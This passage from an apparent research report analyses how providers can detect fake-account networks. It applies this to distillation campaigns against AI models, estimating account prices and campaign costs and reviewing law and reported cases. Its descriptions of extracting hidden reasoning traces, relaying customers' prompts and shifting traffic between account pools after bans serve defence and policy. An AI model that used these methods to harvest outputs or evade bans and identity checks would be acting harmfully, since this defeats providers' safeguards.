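*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as uploading photos or logging in. Its system, SynchroTrap, records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker has trouble varying. Depending on the application, this might be the network address the action came from or the account it promoted. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within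 a set time of each other, such as an hour.

SynchroTrap then measures how similar two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week:

similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions of the two accounts

If two accounts each upload ten photos and eight match, they have 12 distinct actions between them and a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap groups similar accounts into clusters and marks any cluster above a certain size as malicious. In one case, 450 accounts advertising diet pills had uploaded photos in bursts over a week while switching among a small set of IP addresses. The uploads of 450 ordinary users were scattered across times and addresses.

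In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap detected more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and estimated precision above 99%. That figure counts real accounts that attackers had taken over as correct detections, so the precision for fake accounts alone could differ. The average campaign had more than 1,700 accounts, which suggests that SynchroTrap works at about the scale of the campaigns Anthropic describes.

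Cao and colleagues think attackers act in lockstep because machines cost money and customers set deadlines. Attackers could spread the actions out, but they would then get less done in the same time. This seems a sounder basis for detection than the friendship assumption, because it depends on the attacker's budget and deadlines rather than on how carefully other users choose their friends.

### Learned detectors and unfamiliar fakes

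Other systems learn to recognise fakes from labelled examples. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) trained one to judge whole clusters of accounts that one actor might have registered, using statistics on what people typed when signing up, such as names, email addresses and employers. Fifty names and addresses built on the same pattern reveal much more than one plausible name does. An AI provider could use this method before an account sends its first prompt. The signal has probably weakened since 2015, though, because a language model can now invent varied details for each account at almost no cost.

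*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, Facebook's method for detecting fakes among new accounts, a problem that SybilRank set aside. SybilEdge looks at whom a new user tries to befriend and how those people respond, since some people treat fakes and real users differently. It reached an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few friend requests, and it still worked when some of the training labels were wrong or when fakes chose their targets in different ways.

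An AUC of 0.9 means SybilEdge rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random honest one 90% of the time. It doesn't measure how many honest users a company would have to flag to catch most of the fakes. When fakes are rare, as in the earlier example where they were 0.25% of accounts, a detector with this AUC could still flag more honest users than fakes.

A detector trained on known fakes can also miss new kinds. Cao and colleagues' SybilRank paper cites an experiment in which researchers put their own fakes on Facebook. Facebook's automated defence caught only 20% of them, and users had reported almost all of those. People may cope better with new kinds of fakes. For *Social Turing Tests* (2012), Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues showed experts and paid online workers real and fake profiles from Facebook and Renren. The experts were nearly always right, while the workers' accuracy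 varied a lot. But both groups saw profiles full of photos and personal details, and a reviewer at an AI company may have only a business name, a payment record and some prompts.

### Building a graph without friendships

A provider can still infer links from what its customers do or share. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (Zhong and Sastry, 2017) distinguishes links that people declare, such as Facebook friendships, from links that a system infers from activity. Defences against fake accounts mostly use declared links, while spam filters more often use inferred ones, for example by flagging a sender whose many recipients never email each other.

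An AI provider could infer links from several kinds of shared details, all of which some honest customers share too.

| Shared detail | What it may show | Honest customers who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person or company pays for several accounts | A firm with an account for each team; an agency paying for its clients |
| Network address | Requests pass through one building, machine or relay | People in one office, university, mobile network or cloud data centre |
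| Device or browser | Somebody used several accounts on one computer | A family; users of a library or computer lab |
| Referral | One customer brought in another | Colleagues, classmates or followers of a popular tutorial |

A shared card is probably the strongest evidence, since few people pay for a stranger's account. A referral is the closest equivalent to a friendship on a social network, because one customer vouches for another. If a provider required every new customer to have an invitation, it would have a graph like Tuenti's, but it would turn away most of the businesses that now sign up by themselves. Device data helps mainly with chat apps.

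Security researchers disagree about how useful network addresses are for detecting fake accounts. Mohaisen and Kim dismiss address-based tests as useless, because an attacker who controls a botnet (a large group of hijacked computers) has addresses in many places. SynchroTrap's results suggest that this is too strong, at least for the attackers of 2014, many of whom still ran hundreds of accounts from a few addresses. A botnet removes the link that shared addresses create between accounts, but not every attacker has one or wants to pay for it.

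Addresses shared by many accounts are a problem even when nobody is hiding. If the provider links every pair of *k* accounts that use one address, it creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links. A campaign with 50 accounts on one address produces 1,225 links, and a university with 500 customers behind one address produces 124,750. A search for the densest part of this graph would find the university first. The community studies had the same problem, because somebody still has to work out why a group exists after the algorithm finds it.

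Clustering can spread a mistaken link between two accounts to whole groups. SynchroTrap uses single linkage, in which one similar pair of accounts is enough to join two clusters. If a provider applied this to shared addresses, a consultant who worked in two clients' offices could cause both companies to be merged into one suspicious group. The provider can reduce such errors by giving less weight to addresses that many accounts use, or by requiring a second kind of evidence, such as a shared payment card. Both changes also make it easier to miss a campaign that hides among many ordinary users.

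Legitimate resellers are harder to distinguish from proxy networks. A company might open accounts for 200 small businesses, pay for all of them and route their requests through its own servers. The graph would look just like a proxy network's, so the provider would need contracts or identity documents to tell them apart. The provider would then know only that the reseller is a real company, and one of the 200 clients could still be harvesting answers.

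Some honest people also have several accounts. Viswanath and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps work and private life separate, and suggest limiting what extra identities can gain instead of trying to remove them all. For an AI provider, this might mean applying one usage limit to a group of linked accounts. A mistaken link would then slow an honest customer down without locking them out.

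### From public likes to private queries

Several of the best signals of fake accounts on social networks depend on other users. On Renren, people rejected most of the friend requests from fake accounts, and SybilEdge uses similar reactions to detect fakes. Some people who receive spam also report it. A distiller's prompts go only to the model, so there are no other users to reject or report them.

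CopyCatch also depends on the accounts sharing a target. Somebody who buys 10,000 likes wants them all on one page, usually by a deadline, so the accounts have to converge. A distiller wants a large and varied collection of answers and doesn't care which account gets which, so two accounts in the same campaign may never send the same prompt. The provider can look for prompts with similar topics or wording, but thousands of honest programmers also ask about the same popular software. Matching by topic is therefore likely to produce many more false links than matching by page.

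Signals that depend on the attacker's own resources should carry over better. An operator still has to register the accounts, pay for them and run them from somewhere, so patterns in sign-up details, payment cards and IP addresses remain useful, as does SynchroTrap's comparison of IP addresses and times. High volume is also still visible, but it is weaker evidence of abuse on an API than 40 friend requests an hour was on Renren, because businesses routinely send thousands of automated requests.

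Timing falls somewhere in between. Accounts that start and stop together may have one operator, but many companies run large jobs overnight or on the hour, and thousands of unrelated customers will be active together when a new model comes out. SynchroTrap avoided some of these coincidences by also requiring accounts to share an IP address or target. On a direct API, the IP address may belong to a cloud data centre with many tenants, so a match on both timing and address is weaker evidence.

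A provider would also find it harder to check whether its detector was right. Facebook's specialists could look at a diet-pill photo, or trace a like to a malicious browser extension, and reach a fairly confident verdict. SynchroTrap's 99% figure rests on such verdicts. A prompt to an AI model seldom reveals what the customer will do with the answer, so a provider would often have to infer an account's purpose from the same coordination that made it suspicious.

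## What fake accounts cost and whether higher costs deter copying

A provider that can't recognise every fake account can still try to make each one cost its operator more than it earns. Researchers have bought accounts in bulk to learn their prices, often paying a few cents each. API customers also pay for every request, so the account is only part of the cost.

### The condition for deterrence

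A distillation campaign loses money on an account if:

*c* + *np* + *L* > *nv*

- *c* is the cost of getting one working account, including any phone number or identity check.
- *n* is the number of exchanges the account collects before the provider bans it.
- *p* is what the campaign pays for each exchange.
- *L* is the account's share of the expected legal penalty: the probability of a penalty times its size, divided by the number of accounts.
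- *v* is what one exchange is worth to the copier.

Dividing by *n* gives *c*/*n* + *p* + *L*/*n* > *v*, so the cost of an account is spread over all the exchanges it collects. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each account had cost $1, that would have added only 0.15 cents per exchange.

Raising *p* makes honest customers pay more too, unless the provider targets suspicious requests. Anthropic does this by charging for requests its safeguards block. Raising *c* is easier on honest customers because they pay it once and may keep an account for years, while a copying campaign pays it again after every ban. Faster bans reduce *n*, which increases the effect of *c* and *L*.

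Outsiders can only guess at *v*. A copier has no reason to pay much more than the price of the nearest substitute, such as another provider's answers or a ready-made set of transcripts.

### What account sellers charge

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues worked with Twitter, tracking 27 sellers for ten months and buying 121,027 fake accounts. The median price was 4 cents. Sellers filled 70% of orders within a day, and no seller raised its price by more than 3 cents per account.

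Twitter's sign-up checks raised the price of fake accounts. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without. That is 56% more, but the difference is less than 2 cents per account. When Twitter required CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, they blocked 92% of the sellers' attempts, but the sellers kept trying and still registered thousands of accounts.

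Thomas and colleagues then built a detector from patterns in the sellers' sign-ups, such as how their software made up names and how quickly it filled in forms. The detector found several million accounts. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the fakes the 27 sellers had registered. When the researchers immediately placed new orders, 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received were already suspended. Two weeks later, 54% of the 6,879 accounts they received were suspended, as sellers had begun to restock.

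Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in listed prices after the purge, but buyers paid more for each account that worked. At 4 cents per account, a working account cost 40 cents at first, when only 10% worked, and about 9 cents two weeks later, when 46% did. The purge therefore raised the real price about tenfold at first, and left it at roughly double the original two weeks later. The increase was smaller for buyers whose sellers replaced dead accounts.

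Google also used phone verification, which is harder to pass in bulk. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes a ten-month study in which researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 more from Google's data. Slides on the same study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), give prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 purchased accounts within a month, so each account that lasted longer than a month effectively cost about three times the listed price.

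Prices for fake Google accounts fell by 30 to 40% during the study, while sellers were verifying many accounts with phone numbers from free internet-calling services. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each. Prices then rose by about 43 to 67%, back to their earlier level. The timing suggests that Google's restrictions caused the increase, although other market changes may have contributed.

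Google could not simply block every number from the most abused carrier, because 41% of the accounts verified through it were legitimate. The researchers suggest monitoring black-market prices to detect early when a defence is failing. An AI provider could do this by regularly buying accounts for its own service.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index with more recent prices. The index tracks what sellers charge for a single text-message verification on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules.

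When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large seller worked 21% of the time, while those from another worked over 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since many platforms have learned to block virtual ones.

Stricter rules in one country may just move the trade in phone numbers elsewhere. After Russia banned third-party registrations, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries. On WhatsApp, users can see each other's numbers, so someone targeting a country's voters needs a local one. An AI provider's customers can't, so a copying campaign can use numbers from the cheapest country the provider accepts.

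Finished accounts can cost much more than one text message. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of current sellers of accounts, lists one that advertises verified accounts for $2.10 to $40.

### What a large campaign would cost

Suppose a campaign uses 25,000 accounts to collect 25 million exchanges, or 1,000 per account. Token prices differ between models, but this example uses $5 per million tokens in the prompt and $25 per million in the answer. A short exchange, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, costs 5.5 cents. A coding exchange might have a 20,000-token prompt because the model has to read existing files, and with the same length of answer it costs 15 cents.

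The campaign may also have to pay people to pass identity checks. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) mentions a black market where iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, made for the identity project Worldcoin, sold for under $30. The table uses $30 as a rough guess at the price of a hired identity.

| Expense | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 text-message checks, US numbers | $0.26 | $6,500 |
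| 25,000 text-message checks, Japanese numbers | $4.93 | $123,250 |
| 25,000 identity checks passed by hired people | $30 | $750,000 |
| 25 million short exchanges | $0.055 | $1.375 million |
| 25 million coding exchanges | $0.15 | $3.75 million |

Accounts verified with US phone numbers would add less than half a percent to the cost of the short exchanges. A phone check probably wouldn't deter a copier willing to spend over a million dollars on answers. Identity checks at $30 each would add 55% to the cost of the short exchanges and 20% to the cost of coding exchanges.

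Whether the total cost would deter a laboratory depends on its budget. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a reported training cost of roughly $6 million for DeepSeek's R1 model, compared with the billions that leading US laboratories invest. The exchanges would cost 23 to 63% of the $6 million, but less than 0.4% of a $1 billion budget. The $6 million probably excludes salaries and earlier experiments, so a laboratory's budget is likely to be much higher.

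Account costs matter much more if the provider bans accounts quickly. If each account collected only 100 exchanges, the campaign would need 250,000 accounts. Verifying them with US phone numbers would still cost only $65,000, but $30 identity checks would cost $7.5 million, more than R1's reported training cost. The price would probably rise further as sellers ran short of people willing to take the checks. The Cambridge researchers found that WhatsApp verifications cost 15% more on average in the run-up to national elections, probably because demand rose.

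### Subscriptions, free credit and resellers

This calculation assumes that the campaign pays full price for each token, but many buyers pay less. Qian reports that resellers in China usually charge 70 to 90% below official prices. One method is to split a $200-a-month Claude subscription among several users, because heavy use costs much less under a flat fee than through the API.

A subscription moves the usage charge from *p* to *c*, because the operator pays before collecting any exchanges. If the provider bans a $200 subscription after 1,000 exchanges, each exchange has cost 20 cents, nearly four times the API price of a short exchange. If the subscription lasts for 20,000 exchanges, each has cost 1 cent. At that rate, 25 million exchanges would take 1,250 subscriptions and cost $250,000. The subscription becomes cheaper than the API only after about 3,600 short exchanges, so a provider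 can remove the discount by banning accounts before then, as long as the operator paid with its own money and gets no refund.

Free credit can make *c* negative. According to Qian, operators register API accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 credit. At the assumed prices, that credit would pay for about 90 short exchanges. If the only check is a 26-cent text message, an operator gains nearly $5 from each new account. A provider could fix this by withholding the credit until a customer passes a stronger check or pays for some usage.

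Some operators do not pay at all. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists stolen credit cards and chargebacks (payments reversed at the buyer's request) among the sources of resellers' discounts. Even a high price for usage does not deter someone using a stolen card, because the cardholder, the bank or the provider bears the loss. Payment-fraud controls therefore affect copying as well as revenue.

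A laboratory could also buy access through a reseller, which would bear the cost of the accounts. At 10% of the official price, 25 million short exchanges would cost $137,500. But resellers sometimes substitute a cheaper model, which could ruin the data for training. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for the official version. Eight of the Twitter account sellers also tried to cheat their customers, by passing off a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts as new.

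Relayed traffic lowers the cost of data most, because ordinary users help pay for collecting it. If a reseller earns *r* per exchange from its users and saves the answers, the data costs it only *c*/*n* + *p* − *r* per exchange before any legal penalty, which can be zero or less. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that the saved logs are the real source of profit and that cheap access mainly serves to attract users. When Qian wrote in May, nobody had verified how systematically operators sold these logs. Anthropic's September report that SenseTime had bought transcripts makes the claim more credible, but doesn't show how much of the trade depends on selling logs.

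### Identity checks

Anthropic allows up to three Claude accounts per phone number, according to its *Verify your phone number*. It also requires proof of identity for "a few use cases" and when its monitoring raises a concern, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

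In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that applicants needed a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation at a time. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* says an ID could be used again after 90 days, so one person could verify about four organisations a year. A campaign that lost accounts faster than that would have to keep finding new people to verify them.

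If a provider checks only suspicious accounts, an operator that can open another account for 26 cents has little reason to pay someone $30 to get a challenged one through the check. The check then works much like a ban. To make every account cost $30, the provider would have to check everyone before they could use the model.

Even a universal check shows only that a real person took part, and that person may not know what the account is for. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to verify accounts in person. Some of this evidence comes from informal conversations, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Qian also reports that AI-generated documents and faces have passed identity checks at major platforms. If forgeries work reliably, *c* could fall far below $30, and the supply of accounts would no longer be limited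 by the number of people willing to verify them.

Checks on organisations have a similar weakness, because a registered company may be a front for somebody else. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to businesses more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. Enforcing this rule requires reliable ownership records. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, notes that businesses have no standard identifier that works everywhere. The closest thing is the Legal Entity Identifier, a code linked to records of who owns whom. Just over 3 million of these codes exist, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses. A provider that required the code would exclude more than 99% of those businesses, including most small firms.

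Everyone who takes these checks gives up some privacy. Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic views them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal. It also promises not to train models on them. This arrangement reduces the number of copies but leaves one contractor with sensitive data on many people. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating data in this way. People hired to take the checks face worse risks, since whoever recorded their faces and documents could later use them to open fraudulent bank accounts.

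Some honest customers will fail the checks. In *Organization could not be verified*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer paying $200 says they tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID without success. The error messages mention an expired session, so the cause may have been technical. One complaint isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but a paying business could lose access to a model it depends on.

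The burden of identity checks is probably heaviest in poorer countries. Anthropic rejects temporary paper documents, photocopies and digital IDs, which may be all some applicants have, and requires a phone with a camera. A student without a passport may be unable to comply, while a well-funded laboratory can hire someone who has one. If a provider responds to such hiring by distrusting documents from the countries where recruiters work, honest residents will face more checks.

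Identity checks therefore make most sense for access that a copier values highly and relatively few customers need. OpenAI asks for them before granting access to advanced models, which fits this better than checking every casual user would. The checks are also more useful when the provider can quickly detect that an account is harvesting answers, because an expensive account may still be worth buying if it lasts for months.

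### Legal penalties

Legal action could raise costs well beyond the price of an account. Suppose a laboratory with 25,000 fake accounts faced a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected cost would be $5 million, or $200 per account. Just Security argues that laboratories copying American models now face a "near-zero expected cost" because they suffer no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

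Distillation fits poorly into intellectual property law. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that US copyright doesn't apply because a model's answers have no human author and a distiller doesn't copy the provider's software. Patents don't fit either, since training on answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

A trade-secret claim is more plausible, but the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and a provider sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. The best argument for the claim is that thousands of coordinated accounts can extract information that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of life-insurance quotes from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied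 code, and Sokhansanj thinks a similar claim over distillation would very probably fail. The claim would be stronger if a distiller obtained full reasoning traces that the provider keeps private, so hiding them may help a provider in court.

A provider may have a contract claim when a customer breaches its terms of service, but the customer named in the contract may be invented or may be someone hired to show an ID. The provider would have to connect the account to a laboratory, then find a court that could enforce a judgment against it.

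Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the law to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Misusing information they are allowed to see generally doesn't break it, and neither does an ordinary violation of the terms of service. But using a false identity to return after a ban could count as getting around a barrier. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get past the login on a public state website. A ban or identity check may therefore be useful even if a campaign gets past it, because the evasion is easier to prosecute than the distillation.

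Just Security acknowledges that prosecutors would still struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China. It proposes first restricting the laboratories' access to American technology, then sanctioning individuals and proxy operators, and finally freezing the assets of laboratories that continue copying. These steps don't require bringing a defendant to court, but officials would still need evidence that a particular laboratory was responsible. Chinese companies under earlier restrictions have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to escape them. China could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals, which makes the threat of these measures less credible.

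Sokhansanj is more doubtful about sanctions, suggesting they may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. They would probably deter a laboratory with foreign customers and investors more than resellers, because the laboratory has a lot to lose. The reseller business that Qian describes consists mostly of small operators that each handle one or two steps and can be replaced quickly. Penalties can deter the laboratory only if investigators can trace the harvested answers back to it through those resellers.

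## Reported distillation campaigns against AI providers

Anthropic says it has traced harvested answers to seven Chinese companies. Most of the public evidence about distillation campaigns comes from disclosures by Anthropic, other providers and the US government. Like case reports in medicine, these disclosures can show that such campaigns happen and how they work, but not how common they are.

### Three laboratories in February 2026

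On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fake accounts. It didn't say how long the collection took.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. It mostly wanted examples of agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps, and of tool use, in which a model operates other software. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

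Moonshot collected over 3.4 million exchanges on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Moonshot used several types of account, which made them harder to link to one operation.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and also gave it finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. This produces reasoning data for training even if the provider hides the model's actual reasoning. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

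Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, but it describes different evidence for each. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and technical infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans.

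A link to a particular researcher is strong evidence that a laboratory was involved, although the researcher could be using Claude without the employer's knowledge. Product timing is much weaker evidence, since several laboratories may be preparing coding models at once. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which makes a mistake less likely.

The number of accounts is harder to interpret. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but it didn't say which labs used the network. If many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to this network, they may have served its other customers as well as a lab.

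### Alibaba in June

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic made the accusation in a 10 June letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, shortly before a hearing on AI.

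The campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the operators wanted examples of software engineering and agentic reasoning. Anthropic had not previously accused a major Chinese technology conglomerate. Freifeld's account of the letter doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the accounts or identified Alibaba.

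### Alibaba again in September

On 10 September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Some of these were probably already counted in the June figure, because the periods overlap. Even if the whole June total is included, about 122 million exchanges are new.

Many of the new exchanges came after Anthropic wrote to the senators. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so Alibaba could have generated at most 123 million between 1 May and 10 June. At least 28 million of the 151 million must have come later, about as many as Anthropic had reported in the letter.

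Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which hid their origin with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them together, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool, so the ban didn't end the campaign.

The campaign mainly targeted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train three versions of Qwen. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. This benefit is separate from copying and could continue even if Claude's answers were useless as training data.

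The September report gives less detail than the February one on how Anthropic identified each company. It describes a general method in which staff look for accounts in proxy networks and then try to attribute the activity to an organisation. The repeated instruction would help connect the accounts attributed to Alibaba with one another, but wouldn't by itself show that Alibaba was behind them.

### Real customers' requests

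Two of the companies in the September report also sent their own customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot passed some requests for its Kimi model to Claude and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fake accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

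DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who were using its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in about four hours.

Xiaomi saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models, then ran them through Claude to produce training data. It sent over 400,000 requests in 20 days of March and April. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect these conversations, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing fits that explanation, but companies also offer free trials to win customers.

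Customers' prompts would lack the repetitive wording that exposed the February campaigns, but Anthropic could still notice the accounts that sent them, or any instructions a company added to extract reasoning. A relay that only saved Claude's ordinary answers would leave much less evidence.

Relaying also exposes the laboratory's customers. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu, believing it would go only to Kimi. DeepSeek relayed working passwords for a Russian government database. Laboratories that want business and government customers have good reason to avoid such publicity, so publicly disclosing relaying may deter it more than bans do.

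Other laboratories collected data less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts, while MiniMax ran its own proxy network through a shell company that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set up the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models. That may be right, but the choice of models is weak evidence for it, because any Chinese reseller would make most of its money from models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

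Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, used 273 fake accounts over ten days to collect reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. It also had Claude clean up traces the company had already collected, grade other models' answers and write training tasks. Zhipu later tried to copy cyber skills from American models. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3.4 million exchanges that took place during 17 days in June and July.

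Some campaigns begin with a trial. Anthropic found that one laboratory had sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A provider that recognises such a trial may be able to act before most of the harvesting starts.

### Other providers and the US government

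Most of the detailed public figures concern Claude, but other companies have reported the same problem. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025. Google published a report on adversarial distillation in early 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, accused Chinese companies that year.

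In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios. PC Gamer, drawing on the Financial Times, quotes the memo as saying that the government "has information" about these campaigns, but doesn't say whether that information came from American companies or from the government's own intelligence.

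In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". With that wording, the agencies did not accuse the government of directing or paying for the campaigns.

The agencies list the models each company copied from and what it wanted from them. StepFun, for example, collected answers from Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies' list of companies overlaps with Anthropic's, but it includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which suggests the agencies had information from other sources.

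The agencies name the companies and say what each one took, but they don't explain how they traced the traffic to each company. They describe the scale only as millions of exchanges, which is too vague to confirm Anthropic's figure of 151 million.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied from several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those two models until August and September 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, as the advisory itself says, so DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original version. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the agencies got the dates wrong.

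The models that Moonshot allegedly copied from include GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have used it without any account. The advisory's list therefore identifies the models whose outputs a company allegedly used, and only some of those cases are relevant to fake accounts.

The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report says that most of the requests in Moonshot's ten-day relay went to Opus models, and that only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The agencies may have found copying that Anthropic missed, such as the use of purchased transcripts, but public information doesn't show whether they did.

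### How much each account collected

The disclosures give enough information to estimate how busy the accounts were in six cases.

| Case | Period | Exchanges | Fake accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February report | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
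| Alibaba, September report | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Over 800 | Over 800 |
| Zhipu, reasoning traces | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |

These averages can hide large differences. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even with 999 accounts, Moonshot would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges per account, five times the average for the three laboratories.

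The figure of 26 requests a day per account in the June case is probably too low for accounts in use. It is based on all 25,000 accounts working for the full 45 days, but Anthropic was banning accounts and the operators were replacing them. If 3,500 had been active at any one time, as on the busiest day in the September report, each would have sent about 180 requests a day and lasted around six days.

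Still, a limit on each account's volume would have to be very strict to affect most of these campaigns. A cap of 1,000 requests a day is higher than every daily average in the table. A cap of 100 would have cut Alibaba's busiest day from nearly 3 million exchanges to about 350,000, if Alibaba hadn't added accounts. But some honest programmers would reach that cap by midday, because a coding tool may send a new request every time it reads a file or runs a test.

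Alibaba could have got around the cap of 100 by using 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. At 26 cents per US text-message check, verifying the extra 26,500 accounts would have cost about $6,900, which is trivial for a company its size. With a $30 identity check for each extra account, the cost would have been about $800,000.

Spreading requests across many accounts makes a campaign harder to detect by volume, but it also makes the campaign's cost depend more on the price of accounts. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged only 56 requests each over ten days. At that rate, a 26-cent check adds about half a cent per request, while a $30 check adds 54 cents, roughly ten times the 5.5 cents that a short exchange cost in the earlier example. The added cost per request would be lower if the accounts lasted longer than ten days, as they may have. Even so, volume limits and expensive accounts work better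 together than either does alone.

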